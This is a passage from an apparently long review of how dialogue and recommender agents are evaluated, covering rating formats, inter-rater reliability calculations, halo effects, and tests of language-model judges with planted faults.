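|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model without a minimum reply length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| A much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| A model of the same size without training on conversation datasets | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No format gave the highest figure in every row. Pairwise choices separated the first two chatbots much better than ratings did, which Smith and colleagues count as greater sensitivity. But these chatbots differed only in reply length, which is much easier to notice when two replies or conversations are side by side. Raters often favour longer texts, so the comparison may have strengthened that bias rather than shown which chatbot was better.

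The 93% also overstates how often workers preferred the main chatbot's reply, which they did in 80% of their individual choices. The researchers got 93% by leaving out the first reply and awarding each conversation to whichever chatbot had won more of the other five, rules they chose because they separated the chatbots best. Still, 80% is higher than the other formats' figures for that opponent, perhaps because people notice a senseless reply more easily when they are in the middle of the conversation.

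Ratings given at the end of a conversation depended more on later replies than on earlier ones. In the invented conversation, the false offer of tickets might count for more than the remark about colours simply because it came later. Ratings also changed from day to day as different workers took part, so the team had to have all the chatbots rated at the same time.

Pairwise comparison takes a lot of workers' time when there are many chatbots. Rating one chatbot on the study's three questions took about 4.4 hours, or 18 hours for four chatbots. Comparing one pair on one question took about 6 hours. Four chatbots make six pairs, so comparing all of them on three questions would take over 100 hours. Part of this difference is because the researchers collected more judgements per pair than per chatbot.

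Comparisons did much better here than in Finch and colleagues' ABC-Eval study, where they were the least sensitive format. One reason is that most people can quickly say which chatbot they would rather talk to. The ABC-Eval raters instead had to decide, for example, which of two chatbots was more consistent, after reading two 30-message conversations that could be about completely different things.

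Smith and colleagues also collected more data, with at least 191 judgements for each comparison of whole conversations, while the ABC-Eval test used 32. Two of the three chatbots they compared with their main chatbot differed from it in ways that are obvious side by side.

### The case for judging whole conversations

Even Finch and colleagues say scoring whole conversations may be the cheapest and most robust way to measure overall quality. They recommend adding behaviour labels when researchers want to identify particular strengths and weaknesses.

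Besides cost, another reason to rate whole conversations is that some faults don't belong to any single message. If an agent opens ten messages in a row with "Great!", no rater can say which of the ten is at fault. An agent could also ask ten sensible questions about someone's taste in films and never recommend one. A rater labelling each message might find nothing wrong, but one judging the whole conversation would probably call it useless.

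Raters can also answer yes/no questions about whether particular faults appeared anywhere in a conversation. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2025) used this method for 600 conversations in six languages between simulated users and fairly recent chatbots, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Ten language specialists judged whether the chatbot had shown each of eight faults adapted from ABC-Eval, then scored it overall from 1 to 5. The researchers estimate that 100 conversations took about four hours, about as fast as whole-conversation scoring in the ABC-Eval study.

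On average, annotators gave the same yes/no answer more than 89% of the time, not corrected for chance. For repetition, agreement was only about 74%. In interviews, several annotators attributed their disagreements to personal opinion, which fits a definition that required them to judge whether a repetition was unnecessary.

This option's weakness is that a conversation with one contradiction gets the same answer as a conversation with ten. Raters could also write down the numbers of the faulty messages, as on the film form, but they would still have to notice the faults without stopping at every message.

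### A format for each criterion

| Criterion | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Consistency | A label on each contradictory message, with the number of the earlier message it conflicts with |
| Redundancy | A label on each repeated question, recommendation or piece of information, and one question about tiresome habits in the whole conversation |
| Feedback-following | A yes/no answer for each of the user's requests, and a score for progress over the whole conversation |
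| Fluency and naturalness | Labels on messages with language errors, and comparisons of whole conversations for naturalness |

Turn-by-turn labels are the best-supported method for rating consistency. A rater can also point to a contradiction and record the numbers of both messages, so that someone else can check it. Raters can record most redundancy the same way, except for habits that become annoying only through repetition.

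ABC-Eval's labels aren't enough to measure how well an agent follows feedback. The "ignore" label covers only what the user has just said. If a user rules out long films and the agent recommends one five messages later, a rater might label it "partner contradiction" or not label it at all. A checklist of the user's requests would catch that failure.

Raters need to spend little time on fluency when the agent rarely makes language errors. Naturalness is more a matter of degree, so comparing two conversations can reveal differences that a yes/no question would miss. The two conversations should be similar in length.

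A team with little money could ask yes/no questions about every conversation and label individual messages only in those where raters report a fault. It should also label the messages in a random sample of the other conversations, to estimate how many faults the yes/no questions miss.

### Evidence from newer models

Most of this evidence comes from chatbots that made frequent, often obvious mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the ABC-Eval comparison with models from 2025 or 2026.

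*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) includes a small pilot that measured rater agreement on both yes/no questions and choices between replies. People talked to language models about subjects such as money and friendship, answered yes/no questions about each reply, and chose between different versions of it. Three raters then read seven of these conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers, although one rater had been the participant in one of the conversations. The raters agreed with each other on 75% of the yes/no answers but only 58% of the choices. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for yes/no answers and from −0.02 to 0.23 for choices.

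The yes/no questions were about particular behaviours, while the choices were about which reply the participant had liked better, so the apparent support for yes/no questions may not be due to their format alone. More than half of the full set of conversations were with GPT-4o mini, which was already old by 2026.

Having participants label their own conversations can also keep those conversations short. Participants in this study could talk for as long as they liked, but only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which Lubrano and colleagues attribute to the work required for each turn. Short conversations give an agent fewer chances to contradict itself or forget a request. Third-party raters avoid this problem because they label finished conversations.

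The reliability of whole-conversation comparisons varies across recent studies. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two raters per pair chose which system would satisfy the user more. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.19, or 0.30 without ties. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 for three raters comparing dementia-care dialogues.

A new version of the ABC-Eval comparison should train raters for every format and have them judge one criterion per sitting. It should also give each format the same number of rater hours, instead of the same number of conversations, so that raters can judge more conversations in the faster formats.

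## Whether raters agree, and whether they keep the criteria apart

A conversation's score depends partly on who rated it. If one rater gives a recommender 4 out of 5 for accuracy and another gives it 2, the average is 3, but two other raters might have averaged 4.5. If the rater who gave a 2 also gave a 2 on every other criterion, those scores may all reflect a single opinion. Müller and colleagues looked for both problems in conversations about films.

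### Eighteen questions about 200 conversations

The conversations came from ReDial, a public collection in which both speakers are people. *Yearning for Better Metrics* (Müller, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how crowd workers produced it in 2017 and 2018. They met online in pairs, one looking for a film and the other recommending some. Each pair had to exchange at least ten messages and discuss at least four films. The messages average only 6.8 words. In one example, the seeker likes *The Triplets of Belleville*, *Waking Life* and *Mary and Max* and asks for "Anything Artistic", and the recommender suggests *The Boss Baby*, a family comedy.

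In the rating study, 124 native English speakers each read ten conversations, put themselves in the seeker's place, and scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on the 18 qualities in Jin and colleagues' questionnaire for conversational recommenders. One of the ten conversations was deliberately bad, to catch people who weren't reading. The researchers dropped seven people who failed this or another check, or who finished implausibly fast. The remaining 117 each rated nine real conversations, giving 1,053 sets of ratings, with four to eight per conversation.

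The median rater took about 23 minutes, or less than eight seconds per answer including reading time, so few raters can have thought hard about whether a recommender was attentive but not adaptable.

### How much of a score comes from the conversation

Müller and colleagues treat each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + dialogue effect + rater effect + residual

Suppose the mean rating for accuracy is 3.5. A conversation with good recommendations might add 0.6, and a strict rater might subtract 0.8. The residual is whatever remains, caused by things like this rater's fondness for one of the films or a careless click. If the residual is 0.7, the rating is 3.5 + 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.7 = 4.

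Each of the three effects varies, and a statistical program can estimate how much. Call the variance between dialogues D, the variance in raters' strictness S, and the residual variance E. The reliability of a single rating is the share of the total variance that comes from the dialogues:

r = D / (D + S + E)

When researchers average the ratings of k people, strict and lenient raters partly cancel out, and so do careless clicks. The variance from these sources shrinks by a factor of k, while the differences between dialogues remain:

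R(k) = D / (D + (S + E) / k)

Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by D + S + E gives a formula that needs only the single-rater figure:

R(k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For accuracy, r is 0.30, so 30% of the variance in single ratings comes from the conversations and the other 70% from the raters and everything else. Each conversation had 5.14 raters on average (the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to conversations with few raters). The formula then gives 5.14 × 0.30 / (1 + 4.14 × 0.30) = 0.69, the figure Müller and colleagues report for averaged ratings. For humanness, r is only 0.12, and the formula gives 0.41, which also matches their figure.

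### How many raters it takes

In the table below, the columns for one rater and for 5.14 raters come from the study. The other two apply the formula.

| Quality | One rater | Three raters | 5.14 raters | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 7 |
| Understanding | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | about 8 |
| Attentiveness | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 9 |
| Adaptability | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.62 | about 10 |
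| Response quality | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.59 | about 11 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 17 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 22 |

Müller and colleagues call reliability below 0.50 poor, from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, and above 0.75 good. None of the 18 qualities reached good reliability with about five raters. With three raters, the most common number in published studies, more than half of the qualities would have poor reliability.

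Each added rater improves reliability less than the last. The reliability of accuracy scores is 0.30 with one rater, 0.75 with seven and 0.90 with twenty.

These figures apply when researchers want to tell individual conversations apart, for example to pick the worst 20 for a developer to read. A team that only wants to know which of two systems is better can average the ratings over many conversations. That average can be far more stable, as Ji and colleagues found when they repeated their chatbot study.

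### Zeros that strict raters can't explain

Müller and colleagues also fitted a simpler model that leaves out the rater effect. The single-rater reliability from this model, ICC(1), was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities. Averaging several raters' scores left all 17 at zero. Transparency was the exception, at 0.22.

They attribute the zeros to some raters being stricter than others. In their view, this variation hides the differences between dialogues in the simple model, and they appear in the fuller model because it accounts for each rater's habits.

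The two formulas don't support that explanation. Leaving the rater effect out of the model moves strictness into the residual, which becomes S + E. The simple model's reliability is therefore D / (D + S + E), with the same denominator as before. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) makes the same point about models of this kind, whose denominator "necessarily includes all rater-related error". If dialogues account for 30% of the variance in accuracy ratings, both models should give about 0.30, however strict some of the raters are.

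Strictness can push ICC(1) down when the same people rate many of the same dialogues. Raters then disagree within each dialogue, but a strict rater lowers every dialogue's average equally, and the simple model misreads this pattern as a sign that the dialogues hardly differ. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, work out the size of the error when everyone rates everything:

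ICC(1) ≈ (D − S/k) / (D + S + E − S/k)

Even in the worst case, where differences in strictness account for the entire 70% that doesn't come from the dialogues, ICC(1) is 0.19. Each of Müller and colleagues' raters also rated only nine of the 200 dialogues, so two dialogues shared about 0.2 raters on average. With so little overlap, differences in strictness would lower ICC(1) by less than 0.01.

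Other figures in the same table also make the zeros look wrong. Krippendorff's alpha, a common chance-corrected measure of agreement, is 0.28 for accuracy. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that alpha and the intraclass correlation are equal for ordinary numerical scores under the simple model. Müller and colleagues used a version of alpha for ordered categories, so the match need not be exact, but an alpha of 0.28 and an intraclass correlation of 0.00 are much too far apart for that to be the reason. Their explanation also makes the transparency result hard to explain, because raters would have to be strict or lenient about the other 17 qualities but neutral about that one.

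Chance is also an implausible explanation, because the study was large enough to have an 80% probability of detecting a reliability of just 0.06. The most likely cause is a fault in the calculation. Programs that fit these models search for the variances that best match the data, and the search can stop at a variance of exactly zero, the lowest value allowed. RePsychLing's *Convergence, singularity and all that* describes such a case. A mistake in the code could also produce a zero.

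This diagnosis comes from a new analysis of the published figures, not from Müller and colleagues, and it could be wrong. They have released their ratings and code, so anyone can check it by refitting the simple model.

The reliabilities of 0.30 and 0.12 don't depend on the zeros, and alpha supports them. But the paper's other conclusion, that raters mostly agree on the order of the dialogues and differ in strictness, loses most of its support. Müller and colleagues don't publish S and E separately, so the disagreement could be mainly about strictness or mainly about particular conversations.

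### Dealing with strict raters

It would be useful to know whether raters disagree because some are stricter, since strictness is much easier to deal with than other kinds of disagreement. If the same five people rate two conversations, a strict rater lowers both scores and the difference between them stays the same. If different people rate each conversation, the one with the stricter raters looks worse than it is. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2024) shows that strictness distorts such comparisons more when the conversations have fewer raters in common. A team comparing two recommenders should therefore have every rater judge conversations from both.

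A small pilot can show how many raters a study needs. In an example from ten Hove and colleagues, six research assistants each rate 20 of 60 videos of children playing, so every video gets two ratings. The researchers use these ratings to estimate the three variances and calculate how reliable ratings of the remaining videos would be with one, two or more raters. Three ratings per item give better estimates. For 60 film conversations, nine people could provide them by rating 20 each.

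### Why humanness came last

Reliability also depends on how much the conversations differ. Every recommender in ReDial was a person, so the conversations may have differed little in humanness. Including some obviously robotic agents would have made D larger. If D had tripled and nothing else had changed, single-rater reliability would have been 0.29 instead of 0.12. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that people can't judge humanness. The near-zero agreement in Lv and colleagues' blind test of simulated users may have a similar cause, since most of those users seemed real.

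For the same reason, reliability may fall when a developer fixes an agent's worst conversations. A study that reports low agreement should therefore also show how the scores were spread.

### One impression, many scores

In a halo effect, a rater's general impression of quality affects their answers to separate questions. For example, someone who reads the exchange about artistic animation may be annoyed by the suggestion of *The Boss Baby* and give the recommender 1 for accuracy. The same annoyance might lead them to give it 2 for ease of use, although nothing about the conversation was hard to use. The effect can also raise scores, as when a rater gives extra marks for accuracy because the tone was friendly.

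Müller and colleagues looked for redundancy among the qualities by averaging each dialogue's ratings on each quality, calculating the correlation between every pair of qualities, and using a program to group those whose ratings rose and fell together.

| Group | Qualities |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict | Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system, intention to try what it recommends |
| Responsiveness | Attentiveness, adaptability, user control |
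| Competence | Accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness, transparency |
| Separate from the rest | Humanness, rapport, novelty, explanations, how easily the seeker could state preferences |

They conclude that the first three groups collapse into one overall signal because of a strong halo effect. They recommend asking about a few core qualities, such as satisfaction and usefulness, instead of all 18.

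The responsiveness group makes it hard to measure how well a recommender follows feedback. These raters scored attentiveness and adaptability too similarly to show whether a recommender had failed to listen or had listened without changing its suggestions. Their scores for understanding grouped with accuracy instead, perhaps because the raters took a suitable film as a sign that the recommender had understood the request.

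The qualities in the last row may be less separate than they look. Four of them are the least reliable of the 18, and novelty is tied for fifth least reliable. Noisy scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Humanness has a reliability of 0.41 and satisfaction 0.69, so the correlation between their scores could be at most √(0.41 × 0.69), or 0.53, even if the qualities themselves were perfectly correlated. That limit assumes the errors in the two scores are unrelated. They were probably related here, since the same people gave both scores, but noise could still explain part of the separation.

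### The qualities may really go together

Correlations like these would appear even if every rater judged every quality perfectly. A recommender who ignores the seeker can adapt only by luck, and adapting gives the seeker some control over the conversation. Attentiveness, adaptability and control should therefore be correlated in any ordinary set of conversations.

Effort could affect many of the other qualities at once. In their earlier study of ReDial, Müller and colleagues suspected that some of the crowd workers hadn't tried very hard. A worker who wanted to finish quickly would ignore the seeker's hints, name a recent hit and explain nothing. Accuracy, attentiveness and satisfaction would all suffer, and a rater would be right to give low marks for all three.

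Müller and colleagues' data could reflect a halo effect, qualities that actually occur together, or both, which seems most likely. Which explanation is right affects whether it is safe to drop most of the questions, as they advise. If attentive people usually recommend suitable films, one question may be enough for ReDial. But a language model can sound attentive while recommending *Sophie's Choice* to someone who enjoys dark comedies. In that case, a form with only a satisfaction question can't show whether attentiveness or suitability is missing.

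### How to tell the two apart

The existing ratings could provide a first test of whether raters keep the criteria apart, because about five people rated each dialogue. Researchers could compare one rater's score for attentiveness with a different rater's score for adaptability. Two people can't share a passing mood, so any correlation must come from the dialogue. Single ratings are so noisy that this correlation would be small even if the two qualities always went together. With reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.24, it should be at most about 0.24. If two scores from the same rater had a correlation of 0.60, the difference between the two correlations would measure how much individual raters' impressions and strictness had added.

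This test would miss a halo effect that all raters share. If a cheerful tone leads all five raters to overrate the recommendations, their scores will agree across raters too. Researchers can detect this only by changing the conversations.

Researchers could take a good conversation and make several versions of it, each with one fault added. Different raters would judge each version, so that nobody sees the same conversation twice. The unaltered conversation would be the baseline.

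| Planted change | Score that should fall | Score that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Several grammar mistakes in the agent's messages | Fluency | Accuracy of the recommendations |
| The agent repeats a piece of film trivia | Non-redundancy | Fluency |
| The agent recommends a suitable film but never acknowledges the request | Attentiveness | Accuracy of the recommendations |
| The agent warmly acknowledges the request and recommends an unsuitable film | Adaptability | Fluency |

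A fall in the right-hand column would be evidence of a halo effect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* found such falls, and the film study's comparison of template and rewritten dialogues is a rough version of the same test.

Some planted faults inevitably affect more than one criterion. If the model asks a question the user has already answered, for example, its scores for both redundancy and feedback-following should fall. Researchers need to write down beforehand which criteria each fault should affect, or they may later mistake a correct judgement for a halo effect.

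### Asking about one criterion at a time

Raters can't carry an impression from one question to the next if each session has only one question. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) tested this on sentences about restaurants, using the first 100 sentences that each of three systems had generated from data, with three crowd workers per sentence. Workers judged informativeness (whether the sentence included all the useful facts), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have produced it) and overall quality.

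In one arrangement, workers saw the data and answered all three questions in one task. In the other, each question had its own task, and the workers who judged naturalness didn't see the data. The team tried both arrangements with three scoring methods: a six-point scale, scores relative to a reference sentence, and RankME, their own method, in which workers also give relative scores but see the competing sentences together. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for questions asked together and the second is for questions asked separately.

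| Measure | Six-point scale | Relative to a reference | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of naturalness with quality | 0.54, −0.01 | 0.44, −0.03 | 0.28, −0.04 |
| Correlation of informativeness with quality | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.48, 0.71 | 0.55, 0.74 |
| Agreement on naturalness | 0.07, 0.12 | −0.03, 0.27 | 0.11, 0.42 |
| Agreement on quality | 0.02, 0.41 | 0.22, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.68 |
| Agreement on informativeness | 0.93, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.79 | 0.72, 0.82 |

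When workers rated naturalness and quality in separate tasks, the link between the two disappeared. But the workers judging naturalness also couldn't see the data, so they couldn't mark a sentence down for leaving out the price range. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop came from hiding the data and how much from splitting up the questions, or whether splitting them up would cure the halo effect by itself.

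A correlation of zero is also suspiciously low. Workers were told to consider fluency when rating quality, so a clumsy sentence should have scored lower on both. Perhaps the workers who saw the data mostly checked the facts. That would explain why informativeness and quality had a correlation of at least 0.54 even when workers rated them in separate tasks. Novikova and colleagues suggest that the correlation stayed high because workers saw the data for both questions. The quality question also includes adequacy, another name for informativeness, so the two ratings should be related however carefully people answer.

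Agreement about quality also rose, on the same six-point scale, from almost zero to 0.41 when workers had only that question to answer. With RankME it was higher still, at 0.68. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) later used RankME to compare 21 systems, again collecting quality and naturalness ratings separately and hiding the data from the people who judged naturalness.

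These were single sentences, and conversations take much longer to read. Rating eight criteria in separate sessions would mean reading every transcript eight times. The ABC-Eval study split its labels into separate tasks and got encouraging results, though training the raters may also have helped.

A cleaner experiment would show everyone the full conversation and change only the number of questions, with some raters answering all eight and others just one. If attentiveness and adaptability were still closely related when different people judged them, a rater's mood couldn't be the reason. Teams that can't run separate sessions could give each rater two or three largely unrelated questions, such as fluency and factual accuracy, and leave any overall score until the end.

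### Mistakes and differences of taste

More raters and better forms can reduce disagreement, but some of it is worth keeping. Two people may give different scores for several reasons:

| Reason | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| One of them missed something | The agent recommends the same film twice, and one rater doesn't notice | Asking for turn numbers, or a second reading |
| They understood the question differently | One takes "attentive" to mean polite, the other to mean quick to pick up hints | Clearer wording and worked examples |
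| They know different things | Only one has seen *The Boss Baby* | A short plot summary |
| One is stricter | One never gives a 5 | The same raters for every system, or adjusted scores |
| They like different things | One enjoys film trivia, and the other finds it tiresome | Nothing, because both are right |

If raters disagree about whether an agent recommended the same film twice, someone can check the transcript and settle it. Whether the trivia was tiresome is a matter of taste, so a researcher who trains raters until they all agree about it has only taught them the researcher's own taste.

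Each person rated each dialogue once, so the variance model puts both differences of taste and careless clicks in the residual. Asking some raters to score a few dialogues again weeks later would help separate the two. If one person gives the trivia a 5 both times and another gives it a 2 both times, their disagreement is stable, and a follow-up question could reveal whether it is about the trivia or about what the scale means. If each of them gives a 5 the first time and a 2 the second, the scores are mostly noise.

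Averaging ratings reduces noise, but it can hide differences in taste. If ten raters give an agent's jokes 5 and ten give them 1, the average is 3, even though no rater thought the jokes were middling. A new group of 20 people would probably produce a similar average, so the score is fairly stable. The estimate of 22 raters for humanness has the same limitation. It is the number needed for a dependable average, and it doesn't show whether any rater's score is close to that average. Publishing the number of raters who chose each score would show this without requiring new ratings.

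### What only the participant knows

Satisfaction tied with accuracy as the most reliable quality in Müller and colleagues' study, at 0.69 for averaged ratings. But nobody asked the seekers how satisfied they were, so the figure shows only that strangers tend to agree about how satisfied someone in that conversation ought to have been. They could all be wrong about how the seeker felt. For example, most readers would expect *The Boss Baby* to disappoint a lover of artistic animation, but the seeker might have watched it with a four-year-old and been delighted.

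Reliability limits how closely the raters' scores can match the seeker's view, but high reliability doesn't guarantee a close match. Ten Hove and colleagues describe reliability as setting a bound on validity. With a reliability of 0.69, the raters' average could correlate with the seekers' actual satisfaction at up to about 0.83 (the square root of 0.69), but the correlation could also be zero.

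Several other questions on the form have the same problem. A transcript doesn't show whether the seeker waited a long time for a reply, felt pushed towards a film or had trouble putting a preference into words. Intention to use the system is especially odd to rate here, because the seeker was talking to a person. The seekers were also paid workers playing a part, and some may not have wanted to watch a film.

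ReDial includes participants' own labels for whether the seeker had seen and liked each film mentioned. Comparing these labels with the raters' scores for accuracy and novelty would show whether the raters can recognise a good recommendation or only agree with each other about what one looks like. In new studies, participants should answer the questions about satisfaction, trust and control themselves, right after the conversation. Third-party raters can then concentrate on what is in the transcript, such as contradictions, repeated questions and requests the agent ignored.

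## Model judges applying the same criteria

Like a third-party rater, a model judge has only the transcript to work from, but it can score thousands of conversations in an afternoon. Researchers prompt a language model with the criterion and the conversation and ask for a judgment. The model always returns one, so researchers need a way to check whether a score for "redundancy" reflects redundancy or something else.

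### From criterion to prompt

Finch, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis*, published a complete prompt for redundancy. It has five parts:

1. The conversation so far.
2. The question: "Is this response repeating something that has already been said?"
3. The one message to judge.
4. A definition. A message is repetitive if it repeats something from earlier or asks for an answer the user has already given. Useful repetition, such as a clarification, doesn't count.
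5. The form of the answer, which is some reasoning followed by yes or no.

The team started from the human raters' ABC-Eval instructions, but ChatGPT misunderstood parts of them. The worked examples used to train the human raters made its labels worse. When asked to label a whole conversation at once, it often labelled only some of the messages. The final prompt therefore measures "redundancy" differently from the human procedure, although both use the same name.

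A stray phrase can add a second criterion to a prompt. The fluency prompt in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tells the judge to assess only language quality, but reserves the top score for text "indistinguishable from high-quality human writing". A correct but robotic message would lose a point for being unnatural. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) avoids this by listing what the fluency judge must ignore, including false claims, length and whether the text sounds human. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), the top score for coherence originally required "no hallucinations", so an invented fact could lower an answer's coherence score. The researchers corrected the wording and had another model rescore all 960 answers.

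Researchers who use model judges also have to decide how many criteria to put in one prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a model's verdict on one criterion can shift when the other criteria in the prompt change, even though the text being judged stays the same. Separate prompts avoid this, and they are much easier to arrange for a model than separate sessions are for people. The eight questions on the film form would take eight short requests per dialogue, and the model would answer each one without seeing the others.

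### Checking the scores one criterion at a time

To check a judge, researchers have people rate some of the same conversations and compare the two sets of scores for each criterion.

*Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings by people and ten language models on 80 conversations between a simulated user and four recommenders. The people and models followed the same guidelines to score 12 qualities from 0 to 4. Chance-corrected agreement between GPT-4o mini and the human raters was about 0.7 for naturalness and 0.59 for coherence, but 0.34 for the diversity of the recommendations and 0.20 for their novelty.

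"Coherence" in this study means that the agent understands what the user wants and acts on it, so the 0.59 is evidence about feedback-following. The guidelines deduct a point for each reply that fails to do this, down to a score of 1 for three such replies. They give 0 for "more than 4", so there is no score for exactly four.

These agreement figures may be inflated. One recommender ran on GPT-4o mini and the other three on older, weaker systems, and raters agree more easily when some conversations are much better than others. GPT-4o mini also played the user, so it was partly judging its own writing. Each conversation seems to have had only one human rater, so there is no figure for agreement between human raters.

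The models also distinguished between the criteria slightly less well than people did. The average correlation between two criteria was 0.28 in the models' scores and 0.22 in the human scores. The correlation was much higher for some pairs. For coherence and proactiveness, it was 0.84 in GPT-4o mini's scores and below 0.5 in the human scores.

### What a correlation of 0.4 means

Most researchers who use model judges don't publish a comparison of the judges' scores with people's. In the review by Yang and colleagues, which showed model judges overtaking human evaluation in 2025, only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge did so. Another 179 used both human and model judges without comparing them, although in about three quarters of these papers people and models judged at least one of the same criteria.

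Papers that used model judges were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers that didn't, after adjustment for year, task and conference, so model judges haven't simply replaced people. Fluency has become a much less common criterion in human evaluations of dialogue, probably because current models nearly always score well on it.

In papers that compared model judges with people, the two agreed moderately well on overall quality. For fluency and coherence, the median correlation was near or below 0.4, and results varied widely. This finding comes from only 70 papers that researchers read by hand, because the automatic method used for the rest of the review lost most of the numbers in tables. The 70 papers cover different tasks and judges, so 0.4 is a rough summary of past practice and weak evidence about any particular model.

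A low correlation may also result from unreliable human scores. In Müller and colleagues' study of film conversations, a single person's rating of response quality had a reliability of 0.22. Even a judge that knew the true quality of every conversation could reach a correlation of only √0.22, or about 0.47, with such ratings, so a correlation of 0.4 would be excellent.

When most scores are near the top of the scale, a model judge can agree with a person on almost every reply and still show no correlation with them. Suppose a person gives 97 replies out of 100 a 5 for fluency and the other three a 4. A model judge gives a 4 to four different replies and a 5 to the rest. The two agree on 93 replies, yet their scores have a correlation of about −0.04. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about reliability figures, which depend partly on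 how varied the samples are. The same judge can therefore look good on a mixed set of agents and look useless on a set of excellent ones.

### Planting one fault and seeing which scores move

Researchers can avoid both problems by creating the differences themselves. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tried this after noticing that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality sometimes matched people's scores for a different quality better. Their method has five steps:

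1. Collect good texts. They used 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, which GPT-4 had written.
2. Plant one fault in a copy of each text. They had 18 kinds of fault, such as spelling mistakes or a false statement.
3. Decide which of 11 criteria each fault should affect. Forty people checked these decisions on a sample.
4. Have the judge score the original and the faulty copy on every criterion.
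5. Subtract the second score from the first and average the result over all the texts.

A good judge's scores should fall on the criteria the fault affects and stay the same on the rest. The table shows how far some of GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a 1-to-5 scale.

| Planted fault | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repetition | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
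| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.22 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.68 |

One summary was altered to favor Apple's tablets over Samsung's, the reverse of the recommendation in the source conversation. Its grammar is fine, yet conflicting facts like this lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points on average. Putting sentences in the wrong order should have hurt coherence, but it barely affected any score.

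Repetition hardly lowered the judge's fluency scores either, although the definition of fluency required the judge to count it. The human annotators tended to ignore that requirement too, so this is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems.

Longer definitions made little difference. GPT-3.5 gave almost the same scores whether the prompt included a detailed description or just the word "fluency", which suggests that it relied on the criterion's name. Human raters often don't see that name, but a model judge may rely on it more than on the question. Telling the model to ignore everything except the stated criterion helped only slightly and unreliably. GPT-4 was better at detecting the planted faults, but worse at keeping unrelated scores unchanged.

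These models are now obsolete, and Hu and colleagues didn't test conversations. Studies from 2026 have repeated parts of the experiment with other kinds of text. In *MAWILE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna scored texts either on a scale or with yes or no. With both methods, it changed its verdict after at most 6% of harmless edits. It responded correctly to 63% to 65% of harmful edits when using a scale, and to 41% to 55% when answering yes or no. Some of the missed edits may have been too small to turn a "yes" into a "no". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same imbalance. Its judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant edits but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones.

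*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. For instance, a judge that approved an answer for mentioning a risk should reject it when the criterion requires that it not mention the risk. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and some of them may not have been true opposites, but it is unlikely that most of them were flawed in this way.

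Current judges therefore seem steady but not very sensitive, and a steady judge can easily look reliable. It is less clear whether they show a stronger halo effect than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 models on student essays and found more halo in their scores than in a pooled human baseline. When people and models used the same scoring scheme, however, the models showed less halo than people.

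### Finding contradictions and repetition

Finch and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT could find real faults instead of planted ones. They used 1,634 chatbot messages that two people had each labelled for the ABC-Eval study. Simple accuracy is misleading here because such faults are rare. ChatGPT's redundancy labels matched the human labels 88.6% of the time, but in one round of labelling people marked only 129 messages as redundant, so a program that always answered "no" would have matched those labels about 92% of the time.

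A better measure is the F1 score, which looks only at the messages that somebody flagged:

F1 = 2 × messages both flagged / (messages the judge flagged + messages the person flagged)

It is 100% when both flag exactly the same messages and 0% when they have none in common.

| Fault | Two people | ChatGPT | Specialised detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 44.3% | 20.7% | 31.1% |
| Contradicting the user | 48.8% | 18.6% | None available |
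| Redundancy | 58.7% | 32.9% | None available |
| Ignoring the user | 61.6% | 24.9% | 25.2% |

People didn't agree especially well with each other, but ChatGPT agreed with them much less. It flagged 250 messages for self-contradiction, and the published figures imply that a human rater would have confirmed only about one in seven. It also flagged 696 messages for ignoring the user, while human labellers flagged 170 in one round.

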